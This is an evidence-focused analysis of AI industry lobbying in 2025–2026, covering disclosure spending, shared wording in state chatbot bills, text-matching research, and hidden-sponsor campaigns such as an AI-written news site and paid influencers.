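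Bloomberg Government found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure is too high for AI work alone, because it includes the full value of reports that also covered other subjects, and the search terms included "robotics", "smart glasses" and "internet of things". But it leaves out what companies spent on their own lobbying staff, so it could still be too low for AI lobbying as a whole.

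### Did the lobbying "throttle" federal regulation?

Tanglis and O'Grady's data can't support their claim that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Testing it would require knowing how many of the 3,570 lobbyists opposed regulation, and whether Congress would have passed any without them.

Congress passed no broad AI regulation even from 2020 to 2022, when AI lobbying was flat, so the timing doesn't support the claim that increased lobbying blocked it. New bills probably also lead to more lobbying, since they give companies a reason to hire lobbyists. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a tally of at least 99 AI bills introduced in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms.

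Congress may also have other reasons for doing little. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Bloomberg Government that in an election year there is "less appetite to move sweeping legislation" that could look like a victory for the other party. As a lobbyist, he has some interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible. Even with AI lobbying at a record level in 2025, the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously.

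Lobbying may still have had an effect. With 82% of the pairs on the corporate side, companies had many more chances to persuade officials than their critics did. Finding out whether the companies succeeded requires studying the history of particular bills.

### What the companies spent in 2026

The companies' own totals are more precise than the keyword counts, though they cover all federal lobbying and not only AI.

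| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.29 million | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $0.66 million | – | – |

Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives Meta's first-quarter figure, and the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, gives those for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The campaign finance group Issue One compiled the second-quarter figures. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's third-quarter total, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the other third-quarter figures.

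Comparisons between companies are rough. Anthropic used the lobbying act's definition of lobbying, while Nvidia used the tax code's, which also includes state lobbying and appeals to the public but covers fewer federal officials. Meta spends the most, but it also has social networks and an advertising business to defend.

POGO, a government watchdog, puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the three companies' reports add up to $5.79 million. POGO probably added the fees that outside firms reported for the same companies, which would count them twice, since a company's own total should already include them. Infobae's nine-month figure for Nvidia fits this explanation, at $6.04 million compared with $4.69 million in Nvidia's own three reports. Infobae attributes the discrepancy to different accounting methods, but that can't explain it, because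 the choice of method doesn't change the sum of three published numbers.

Andreessen Horowitz illustrates why spending is a poor measure of access. The firm spent $1.3 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, on subjects including AI, digital assets and tax, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026 it spent about half as much, yet Bloomberg Law reported that year that the firm had unusual access to senior officials.

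Not all of the increased spending reflects opposition to safety rules. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that in the third quarter Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety and on who should pay for data centres' electricity, while OpenAI lobbied on copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Military contractors are also spending more. Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* cites an OpenSecrets finding that dozens of AI defence companies spent more than $10 million in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $9.4 million over the same period.

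Anthropic supports some AI safety rules, and advocacy groups pay lobbyists too, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But the gap in resources is large. Truthout found that groups concerned with AI risk and civil rights typically spend in the low six figures a year or less, while Microsoft reported $10.1 million for 2025 across all subjects.

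### Outside the federal register

Companies can pay for a lot of influence without reporting it. According to Bloomberg Government, the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners advises the defence company TurbineOne on its AI message but isn't registered to lobby for it, so neither discloses the fees. Most public relations work is also missing from lobbying disclosures.

Federal records also omit most details of lobbying in the states, where legislators have passed the main AI safety laws. State registers fill part of this gap. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to list the bills they tried to influence, such as SB 1047 or SB 53, but not to give their position on them. Colorado asks lobbyists whether they support, oppose or are only monitoring a bill, so its register is better evidence than the federal one of who opposed the state's AI Act.

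### Signs of coordination in the records

Lobbying reports are good evidence of shared consultants. In the second quarter of 2026, 31 outside lobbyists worked for at least two of six large technology companies, according to Issue One. The same six companies had 307 lobbyists in the previous quarter, Fortune (2026) reported, so probably about a tenth of their lobbyists work for more than one of them. BGR Government Affairs is registered for Andreessen Horowitz and also files reports for Nvidia. Andreessen Horowitz paid another lobbying firm, Miller Strategies, $120,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, and OpenAI also paid the firm that quarter.

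A researcher can check whether a shared lobbyist worked on one bill for two clients at once by looking for the same name, quarter and bill number in both clients' reports. Vague descriptions like OpenAI's make matches hard to find, and a match would not show whether the clients had agreed on a position or knew of each other's plans.

Public Citizen's figures imply that the average AI lobbyist had 1.3 AI clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025, so sharing a lobbyist has become more common.

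Disclosure records can also show companies cooperating on issues other than AI safety. Tanglis and O'Grady note that OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hired lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025. The coalition's members openly pool money and share lobbyists, but they do so to promote data centres, and they disagree about safety laws.

The field for affiliated organisations is the part of the forms that comes closest to showing common direction. According to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, registrants must name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and takes an active part in planning or supervising it. Anthropic and Nvidia added none in their reports for early 2026. This is weak evidence against hidden direction, because an organisation that only pays or only helps to plan doesn't have to be named.

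## Comparing the wording of bills and arguments

Lobbying reports seldom disclose what a company asked for. The wording of a bill sometimes reveals it, because a clause that appears almost word for word in several states' bills probably came from one document. Such a match can show that two texts share a source, but people tend to infer more from it than that. It doesn't show who wrote the source or whether the law would have been different without it.

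### Methods and baselines

Exact matching is the simplest method. A program cuts each text into overlapping strings of, say, ten words and counts the strings that two texts share. Long matches rarely happen by chance, so the method gives few false alarms once the researcher removes standard legal phrases. But it misses paraphrases, and routine editing can break up a long match. For example, the same ban reads "shall not" in a Nebraska bill and "may not" in an Arizona one.

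Comparing texts by meaning catches paraphrases. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and a program measures how close the vectors are. Texts about similar things get similar vectors, so this method also matches texts by people who merely care about the same subject. It can even match texts by opponents, since they often use much the same vocabulary.

To identify who wrote a bill's wording, a researcher needs a dated draft, dated proof that a lobbyist gave it to the sponsor, and a later bill with similar wording. This evidence usually comes from emails, file histories or a participant's account. The method misses anything said by phone, and a sponsor who already wanted a clause might have written a similar one without the lobbyist's draft.

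Attempts to trace a bill's wording to a lobbyist often fail because the sponsor doesn't say who asked for it. CalMatters' *Google launched behind-the-scenes campaign against California privacy legislation; it passed anyway* (2025) described how Google emailed small business owners a petition against a browser privacy bill, under the name of a group that it funds. The bill's sponsor, Josh Lowenthal, later added liability protections for browser companies. When CalMatters asked who had wanted them, he credited "colleagues and stakeholders". The change suited Google, but his answer doesn't show whether Google asked for it.

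Whatever the method, matching wording means little without a baseline, because legislators often copy one another. Oregon and Washington adapted parts of California's 2025 chatbot law, SB 243, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. Advocates also supply text. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, for example, is openly published model legislation endorsed by more than 70 organisations. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. To show that a handful of these came from a separate source, a researcher would have to find wording that they share with each other but not with the rest.

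### The 2026 chatbot bills

In March 2026 the AI news site Transformer reported on similar chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. The bills generally require operators to make clear that a chatbot isn't human, to respond properly when users mention suicide, and to protect minors from sexual content. The case is evidence of how a company can influence the wording of state laws, but because the bills are about child safety, it isn't evidence of opposition to laws on catastrophic risk.

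Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared the bills with a new Oregon law and found the same structure with three differences. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service. They limited lawsuits by victims, in some cases by leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. Their rules for minors also might not apply if a company only suspected that a user was a child. Transformer inferred from the similar exemptions that the bills "were coordinated in some form".

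The comparison with Oregon is the weak part of this argument. BillTrack50's *AZ HB2311* (2026) dates the Arizona bill to 15 January, Nebraska's came on 21 January, and FastDemocracy's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates Hawaii's to 23 January. Oregon's was not introduced until 2 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions* (2026). So at least three of the six weren't modelled on Oregon's bill, unless their sponsors had seen an unpublished draft. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) also uses a different key term, "artificial intelligence companion", and Miller Nash notes that only private lawsuits can enforce it.

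The provisions that the six bills share with Oregon's may come from California's SB 243. In April 2025 that bill already contained a suicide protocol and a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers tackle potential dangers of AI chatbots* (2025). Any legislator could have copied those provisions from the public bill.

The resemblance among the bills themselves is much stronger evidence, and is clearest in the Arizona Legislature's *artificial intelligence service; disclosures; requirements* (2026), the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026). Officials and companies quoted the first version of Hawaii's bill in testimony published with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer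 Affairs* (2026).

| Clause | Arizona | Nebraska | Colorado | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots inside other products | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered at first |
| When the rules for minors apply | "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of age | Same words | "knows or has reasonable certainty" | Same words as Arizona in the March version |
| Romantic talk with minors | No "statements that simulate romantic or sexual innuendos" | Same words | Same phrase in the singular | Same words as Arizona |
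| Reminder that the chatbot is AI | Every three hours | Every three hours | Every three hours | Every hour at first |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general; Google thought one clause also allowed private suits |

The Arizona, Nebraska and Colorado bills share 21 consecutive words in their definitions of the service they cover, ending with "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction through textual, visual, or aural communications". Hawaii's bill also contains the 12 quoted words. Arizona, Nebraska and Colorado then list the same six exemptions in the same order, from tools for developers to software that a business uses only internally. All three also exclude app stores and search engines that only provide access to a chatbot, as does the law that the Idaho Legislature (2026) passed.

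The clause on innuendos most strongly suggests a shared source. An innuendo is an indirect suggestion, so "simulating" one is an odd idea, and Hawaii's attorney general complained that it was unclear which statements the phrase would cover. Two drafters working independently are unlikely to choose the same awkward wording, though they might choose the same sensible wording. For the same reason, scholars use shared mistakes to trace how medieval scribes copied manuscripts.

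Arizona's and Nebraska's bills almost certainly came from the same draft, and Colorado's, Hawaii's and Idaho's very probably did too. The case for including Georgia's bill rests on Transformer's description, and that bill lacked the most distinctive exemption.

### Google's part

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, according to Transformer. It would benefit from the exemptions because it runs an app store, a search engine and a voice assistant, and builds its Gemini model into other products. But several of its competitors would benefit too, so the benefit alone doesn't show who wrote the exemptions.

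Google's testimony in Hawaii on 10 February is better evidence. It supported the bill and requested eight changes. Four of them would have brought the bill closer to the ones in Arizona and Nebraska: reminders every three hours instead of every hour, exemptions for chatbots inside other products and for guests without an account, and the removal of a clause that might allow private lawsuits. Google gave reasons for each. It said, for example, that the rules could only work for users who were logged in, and that the bill shouldn't cover products like Google Maps, which uses AI to suggest places to visit.

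One plausible explanation is that somebody in Hawaii made the common draft stricter, and Google then asked for the original terms back. That would mean the common draft was close to what Google wanted. It wouldn't show that Google wrote the draft, because a company that likes a bill in one state can ask for the same terms in another.

By mid-March, Transformer counted Hawaii's bill among those that exempted chatbots inside other services, so the text had moved toward Google's position on that point within five weeks. But Google made its requests in public, under its own name, and supplying wording to a committee is ordinary. At the same February hearing, the attorney general offered ready-made definitions, and the consumer protection office asked for a data clause from another Hawaii bill.

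Transformer asked Google and the bills' sponsors about the exemptions and Google's part in the legislation, but none responded. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. He also criticised the rules on minors, arguing that they could push companies to check ages and collect more data. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, told Transformer that technology lobbyists supply the full text of bills and then use proxy groups to create an appearance of local support.

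Bagchi's account explains why the exemptions are alike, but not why the bills share whole definitions and an awkward phrase. Those must have come from a common document, though he may well never have seen it. Wording and public testimony can't settle whether Google wrote that document or merely liked it, but a dated draft could.

Not every company wanted the bills that Google supported. In *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, Bos (2026) opposed Hawaii's bill on behalf of the trade group NetChoice. Aidgentic, a small firm that builds automation tools on other companies' models, also objected. It argued that the companies that train the models, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, should be responsible for harmful output. Arizona's and Nebraska's bills do nearly the opposite, protecting a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the rules. The bills' shared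 wording therefore favours large developers over small firms that build on their models, and it would be too broad to say that "industry" wrote it.

### What became of the bills

The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) records that nobody testified against the Nebraska bill and that the committee approved it 8–0. Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* reported that Google and two business groups spoke in favour, but so did the psychologist Mary Pipher. The bill became law in April as part of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which also covers farm data, although Transformer had expected it to die in committee.

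Colorado's bill changed more on its way to the governor, who signed it on 29 May, so whoever wrote the common draft did not control what Colorado did with it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, operators must use reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate users' ages. This duty was not in the bill as introduced and is close to what Bagchi had warned against. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) proposed that the exemption for built-in chatbots not cover social media features or products designed to simulate emotional companionship.

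*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June, including Georgia and Idaho but not Arizona. Hawaii's governor signed his state's bill in July.

These bills have only a weak connection to frontier AI law. CCIA (2026) opposed LB 1083, a separate Nebraska bill covering frontier models and large chatbot providers, and its comments linked to an editorial in favour of LB 1185. Groups can support a mild bill to head off a stricter one. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that several industry groups first opposed two California chatbot bills and then, after winning concessions, backed SB 243 as an alternative to the stricter AB 1064. The link in CCIA's comments is not enough to show that the same thing happened in Nebraska.

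### Two attempts to automate the search

A researcher can compare six bills by hand, but a legislature produces thousands of texts. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023), Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues used software to look for links between members of the parliament and lobby groups. They collected 48,970 English position papers from 2,558 trade associations, professional bodies, unions and nonprofits, along with 51,432 speeches and 88,853 amendments from the parliament's 2014–2019 term. They used ChatGPT to condense each paper and speech into a few sentences, and another model to turn these summaries into vectors. They then scored each pair of politician and lobby group by how similar their two closest texts were.

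Matching texts by similarity alone produced some bad pairs. A speech in favour of a data-transfer agreement with the United States scored 0.904 against a position paper opposing the agreement, almost as high as the 0.916 for two texts that agreed about pensions. The team therefore used another model to estimate whether one text supported or contradicted the other, and discarded pairs where contradiction was more likely.

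No list of true links exists, so Suresh and colleagues checked their scores against 8,754 pairs in which one side had retweeted the other and 1,365 pairs that had held a disclosed meeting. With the contradiction filter, a linked pair outscored an unlinked one about 76% of the time for retweets and 77% for meetings, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those figures overstate how much comparing the texts helps. The team also tested a score that ignored content and multiplied the number of amendments a politician had proposed by the number of position papers a group had published. For meetings, this score ranked linked pairs above unlinked ones 72% of the time. Busy politicians meet busy lobby groups, and a method that picks the closest two texts will tend to favour people who produce many texts. For retweets, the best such activity count reached only 65%, so the content mattered more there.

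False alarms are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to accuse a particular politician. At the team's chosen threshold, the method flagged 32.5% of the pairs of Twitter accounts with a retweet between them and 5% of the pairs without one. With about 1.1 million possible pairs, that is roughly 2,800 flagged pairs with a retweet and 55,000 without. Many of the 55,000 may share views despite never having retweeted each other, but a flag does not prove a relationship.

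Broad patterns are more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. Environmental and social groups matched mostly with the left, and technology, farming and pharmaceutical groups with the right, as one would expect if politicians and lobby groups simply had similar ideologies. Suresh and colleagues say that a link means converging views, not necessarily influence, and they published no links for individual politicians. The meetings they used date from the following term, so they can't show that a lobby group spoke to a politician before the politician took its view. The study excluded individual companies, so it could detect a firm like Google only through the associations it belongs to.

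Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, asked whether lobbied bills in the US Congress are worded differently from others. They trained several models on about 54,000 bills that appeared in lobbying records and 48,500 that didn't. The best models classified 78% of unseen bills correctly. Accuracy rose to about 88% when the lobbied group contained only bills with at least 50 recorded instances of lobbying.

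Much of this probably comes from recognising subjects that attract lobbyists. Many organisations lobby on health, but few lobby on commemorations. Guessing from a bill's subject category alone would be right about 63% of the time, based on the study's breakdown. The words that helped the model most included topics, such as insurance and patents, and the names of members of Congress. A bill about patents would attract lobbyists even if none of them had influenced its text. Slobozhan and colleagues assumed that lobbying changes a bill's wording, but their results don't test that assumption.

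They also applied the model to bills with no recorded lobbying. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, an early AI bill, was among the 25 it rated most likely to have been lobbied. They suggest that lobbying on such bills may be unreported, or that records may lag behind. A researcher could reasonably use the score to decide which bills to investigate, but it doesn't show who lobbied or for which side.

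### "Patchwork" and "stifles innovation"

Arguments spread more easily than bill text, and the most common ones are the least useful as evidence of coordination. Google told Hawaii's senators that hourly reminders would add to an "unworkable patchwork" of state laws. Anyone who thinks fifty different sets of rules are costly is likely to use the word "patchwork". The claim that regulation stifles innovation was the most common argument in the news articles Birhane and colleagues studied. Even Steve Padilla, who co-wrote SB 243, told reporters that "technological innovation is crucial" before arguing for his bill. Repeating either phrase shows only that people share an opinion, or perhaps just a political vocabulary.

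Different objections to one bill suggest that its opponents formed their views separately. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that SB 243 would burden general-purpose models, according to the Los Angeles Times, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected on free-speech grounds. People can also reach the free-speech argument independently, because it comes from the Constitution. Hawaii's attorney general raised free-speech concerns about a bill in her state that Google was supporting.

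A repeated argument is better evidence of shared talking points when it is specific and its spread can be traced. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, wrote in a San Diego newspaper that AB 1064 defined AI companions so broadly that it could hold back educational tools for children. The article circulated in the California legislature, Lima-Strong reported, and the same argument featured prominently in advertisements by the American Innovators Network, a coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz. The advertisers may have worked with Kovacevich's group, or they may have just read his published article.

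A word that appears in explanations of a bill but not in its text can also be a clue. Google's Hawaii testimony praised a ban on "gamification", meaning points and rewards that keep children chatting. The Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose* for its bill, introduced three days later, also put the word in quotation marks. The Arizona, Nebraska and Colorado bills contain the ban but not the word. Idaho's sponsors may have worked from a briefing that Google also used. But "gamification" is a common term in the technology industry, so the match is much weaker evidence than the simulated innuendos.

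## Finding out who pays for a website, an advertisement or an influencer

Google made its requests in Hawaii under its own name. Other messages about AI law reach the public through websites, advertisements and social media accounts that don't identify a sponsor. A front group is an organisation or outlet that looks independent but secretly works for someone else. To prove that something is a front group, an investigator has to identify the sponsor and then show that the sponsor directed the work or at least knew about it, which is usually harder.

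### Tools for tracing a sponsor

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission by the sponsor or operator | Who did the work | Whether people higher up knew | Very strong |
| Leaked pitch, or a contractor's account | The client and the task | Whether the contractor described the client correctly | Strong |
| Election filings | Payments to and from a political committee | Money that passes through nonprofits or new companies | Strong |
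| Advertising libraries | The advertiser's name, the dates, and estimates of cost and reach | Who funds the advertiser | Strong for the advertiser only |
| Website code and tracking links | How a site works, or which agency ran a campaign | The client | Fairly strong for the operator, weak for the client |
| Company filings | Legal officers and date of creation | Donors and instructions | Moderate |
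| Staff histories | Who has worked with whom | Who makes the decisions now | Weak |
| Similar posts or matching dates | Very little alone | Nearly everything | Very weak |

The advertising libraries that Google and Meta publish are most useful when combined with election filings. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Google's library listed the advertisers as Think Big and American Mission, and election filings showed that Leading the Future had given each of them $20 million. Koltai found the same pattern among supporters of safety rules, where the nonprofit Public First Action funds one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

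When a committee pays a new company that then pays others, though, election filings may name only the company. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Website code can show that several sites have the same builder without revealing who the builder is. The Florida Trib's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026) investigated the South Florida Standard, whose journalists were invented, with fake photographs and biographies. A journalism professor found traces in the site's code that connected it to sites in South Carolina and California, but the people responsible were still hard to identify. Straight Arrow's *Cluster of AI news sites suddenly go dark* was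 able to confirm who created a group of 21 similar sites, because Anton Lucanus acknowledged in a statement that they were his project.

Imitating a news outlet is also fairly common in American politics. Tharp (2026) found in *To persuade voters, campaigns and PACs make their own news brands* that groups on both sides do it. Over 90 days, the main Senate Republican super PAC and its affiliated nonprofit spent more than $1.3 million on Facebook advertisements from pages that looked like news outlets. So a fake news site that covers AI isn't necessarily the work of the AI industry.

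### The AI Alliance's advertisements

The AI Alliance, the coalition that Meta and IBM launched in 2023, ran a campaign against New York's RAISE Act that had no hidden sponsor. It had already told legislators in a June 2025 letter that the bill was "unworkable". *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), published in The Verge, reports that the Alliance's advertisements began on 23 November and warned that the law would "stifle job growth". Based on Meta's advertising library, Field estimated that the advertisements cost between $17,000 and $25,000 over about a month and may have reached more than two million people.

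If those estimates are right, the Alliance paid about one cent per person reached. Reach is a weak measure of persuasion because it includes people who scrolled past. Think Big spent far more, $118,350, in a single week opposing the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version of the bill in December, but a campaign this cheap probably did little to weaken it.

It is less clear whose views the advertisements represented. The Alliance's members include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon and other universities, as well as technology companies. Field asked nine academic members whether they knew about the campaign. Eight did not respond, and Northeastern University replied but did not comment before publication. Their silence doesn't show whether they knew about the advertisements or agreed with them. The membership list is also poor evidence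 that these universities opposed the RAISE Act, because the Alliance runs technical working groups and catalogues datasets, so a university could have joined for reasons unrelated to legislation.

### The Wire by Acutus

The Wire by Acutus was an anonymous news site that launched on 29 December 2025 with no bylines or named editors. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen", who asked him to comment for an Acutus story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the story's title, described the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written interview. It came from a general address, and web searches found no reporter of that name at Acutus.

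Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston isn't neutral. He believes the political network he was investigating had also targeted him through an anonymous account, and a reader complained that his own publication, Model Republic, should disclose its funding. But much of his evidence was on a public website, where others could check it.

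For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran the email and all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram classified the email and 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated, another 28% of the articles as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written.

Pangram's maker claims that the program almost never flags human writing, and Johnston considers the claim credible. Even with an error rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag only about one of 94 human-written articles, so random mistakes can't account for the 91 it flagged. But the mistakes might not be random, since the program could repeatedly mistake one writer's formulaic style for AI writing. A detector's percentages are also easy to misread. GPTZero, another detector, gave a 96% chance that AI had written one of the articles on Lucanus's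 sites, but that figure is the program's own confidence, not the share of such verdicts that prove correct. Detectors also can't show how much checking a person did or who ordered the article.

The site's code is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's writing style. Acutus sent part of its private editing tools to every visitor's browser. In them, Johnston found a field for background information for the AI to use in writing a story, another for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask, and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". The site also exposed its story database, including records of an automated review. In the median article, 44 seconds passed between resolving the first problem and the last, and someone published the article ten seconds later. The automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but Acutus published them anyway.

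"Michael Chen" was probably software too, since the code refers to interviews that an "agent" would submit. At least one expert, the Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, seems to have believed he was dealing with people. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had shared his thoughts with a site produced by independent journalists.

It is much harder to establish who was behind the site. Johnston's chain runs through Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm in New Hampshire, and Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy.

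| Link | Evidence | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the articles | Code, editing records and detector results | Documented |
| Novus ran Acutus | Posts by Novus's president, and overlap between the articles and Novus's clients | Inferred |
| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's own client list | Documented, but not what the work was |
| Targeted Victory has ties to Leading the Future | Zac Moffatt oversees the first and co-launched the second | Documented |
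| A Leading the Future contractor used Acutus | Leading the Future's own statement | Documented, but not who the contractor was |
| Leading the Future knew of or ordered the articles | The links above | Inferred, and Leading the Future denies it |
| OpenAI had a part in Acutus | Its president's donations to Leading the Future | Inferred |

The connection between Acutus and Novus is the weakest part of Johnston's original argument. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. Acutus also quoted Hynes as an expert. One Acutus article attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans, while the drug makers' trade group PhRMA was lobbying to regulate them. The article's internal records listed "PhRMA statements" as a source, although the published text quoted nobody from PhRMA.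 Novus lists PhRMA as a client. This is good evidence that Hynes had some connection with the site, but it is also consistent with him supplying material to a site that somebody else ran.

The link between Targeted Victory and Leading the Future is much firmer. *Zac Moffatt*, a profile on the website of Targeted Victory's parent company, Stagwell, lists Moffatt's roles at both organizations. The profile doesn't show that he used one role to serve the other.

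Leading the Future then acknowledged more than Johnston had been able to prove. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* quotes the super PAC's statement that an outside vendor appeared to have used Acutus "without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. The statement didn't name the vendor, so Novus's role remains unproven, and it didn't explain what the vendor had used the site for. Johnston's article contains no response from Novus or Targeted Victory. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* fairly calls OpenAI's links to the site circumstantial. OpenAI had not replied by the time that article was published.

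By August 2026 Acutus was still online but had published nothing since Johnston's article, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*. The Plagiarism Today article exaggerates in calling Acutus "backed by massive companies". It also says almost all of the site's stories supported issues and companies that Novus represents, whereas Johnston judged that more than a third read like paid advocacy.

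Only about 15% of the stories, or roughly 14, were about AI. Others favoured drug makers, cryptocurrency firms, property groups and several Republican Senate candidates. Acutus therefore looks more like a public relations firm's tool for many clients than a newspaper for the AI industry. It had almost no readers, so it can hardly have changed public opinion, but it could still hurt individuals. After the AI safety advocate John Sherman made remarks on his podcast about people burning down data centres, Acutus named the clients of his video firm and reported asking each whether it would keep working with him.

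### Paid influencers and anonymous accounts

The evidence is much more direct for the influencer campaign that Taylor Lorenz exposed in WIRED in May 2026, because people who worked on it described it. The client was Build American AI, an issue-advocacy nonprofit in Leading the Future's network. According to Obsolete, an agency had offered Lorenz money to take part. An employee of SM4, the agency running the campaign, told her the campaign aimed to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans.

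The campaign had two stages, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary, *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, labelled a 1 April post as an advertisement but didn't name the advertiser. When The Insider looked at the post later, Build American AI was listed as a partner.

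In the second stage, agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video about China. In the suggested script, the influencer claimed to have just learned that China was trying to overtake the United States in AI, and warned that China might then get their personal data and their children's, and take American jobs. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* also lists national security as a suggested theme. The script mentioned no bill, so it is weak evidence of lobbying against any particular safety law. But it did promote the idea of a race with China, which is an example of the agenda-setting in Wei and colleagues' study.

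OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. Palantir also denied funding them. WIRED could not get comments from Perplexity or Andreessen Horowitz. None of this contradicts the main finding that Build American AI was the client. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the agency said it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders.

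Build American AI was also behind accounts that concealed who ran them. Lorenz and Johnston noticed in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* that an X account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after the nonprofit filed its incorporation papers in Nevada in July 2025. In October, around the time the nonprofit began campaigning publicly, the account started arguing about AI with "Jonathan Doomer", an account that posed as an opponent of AI and had begun posting about it that same day. These dates are weak evidence on their own, since many accounts appear in any given month, but in June 2026 Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several of the anonymous accounts.

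"Jonathan Doomer" used violent language and posted a picture of an assault rifle. People connected with the super PAC had blamed similar language for attacks on the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The admission matters because a vendor working for opponents of safety advocates invented some of the extremism. As with Acutus, the admission puts the blame on an outside vendor, and it doesn't establish whether anyone at the nonprofit approved the posts.

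Similar posts by real influencers are easier to find but harder to interpret. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, pointed to suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservatives against the AI OVERWATCH Act, the bill on chip exports. These conservatives may have received the same instructions, but political commentators also copy each other without being paid.

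Tracking links provide better evidence. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* connected more than 80 influencers to the marketing agency Urban Legend. Their links passed through the same intermediate web address before reaching the linked article, and many then carried a tag naming the agency. The investigation found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

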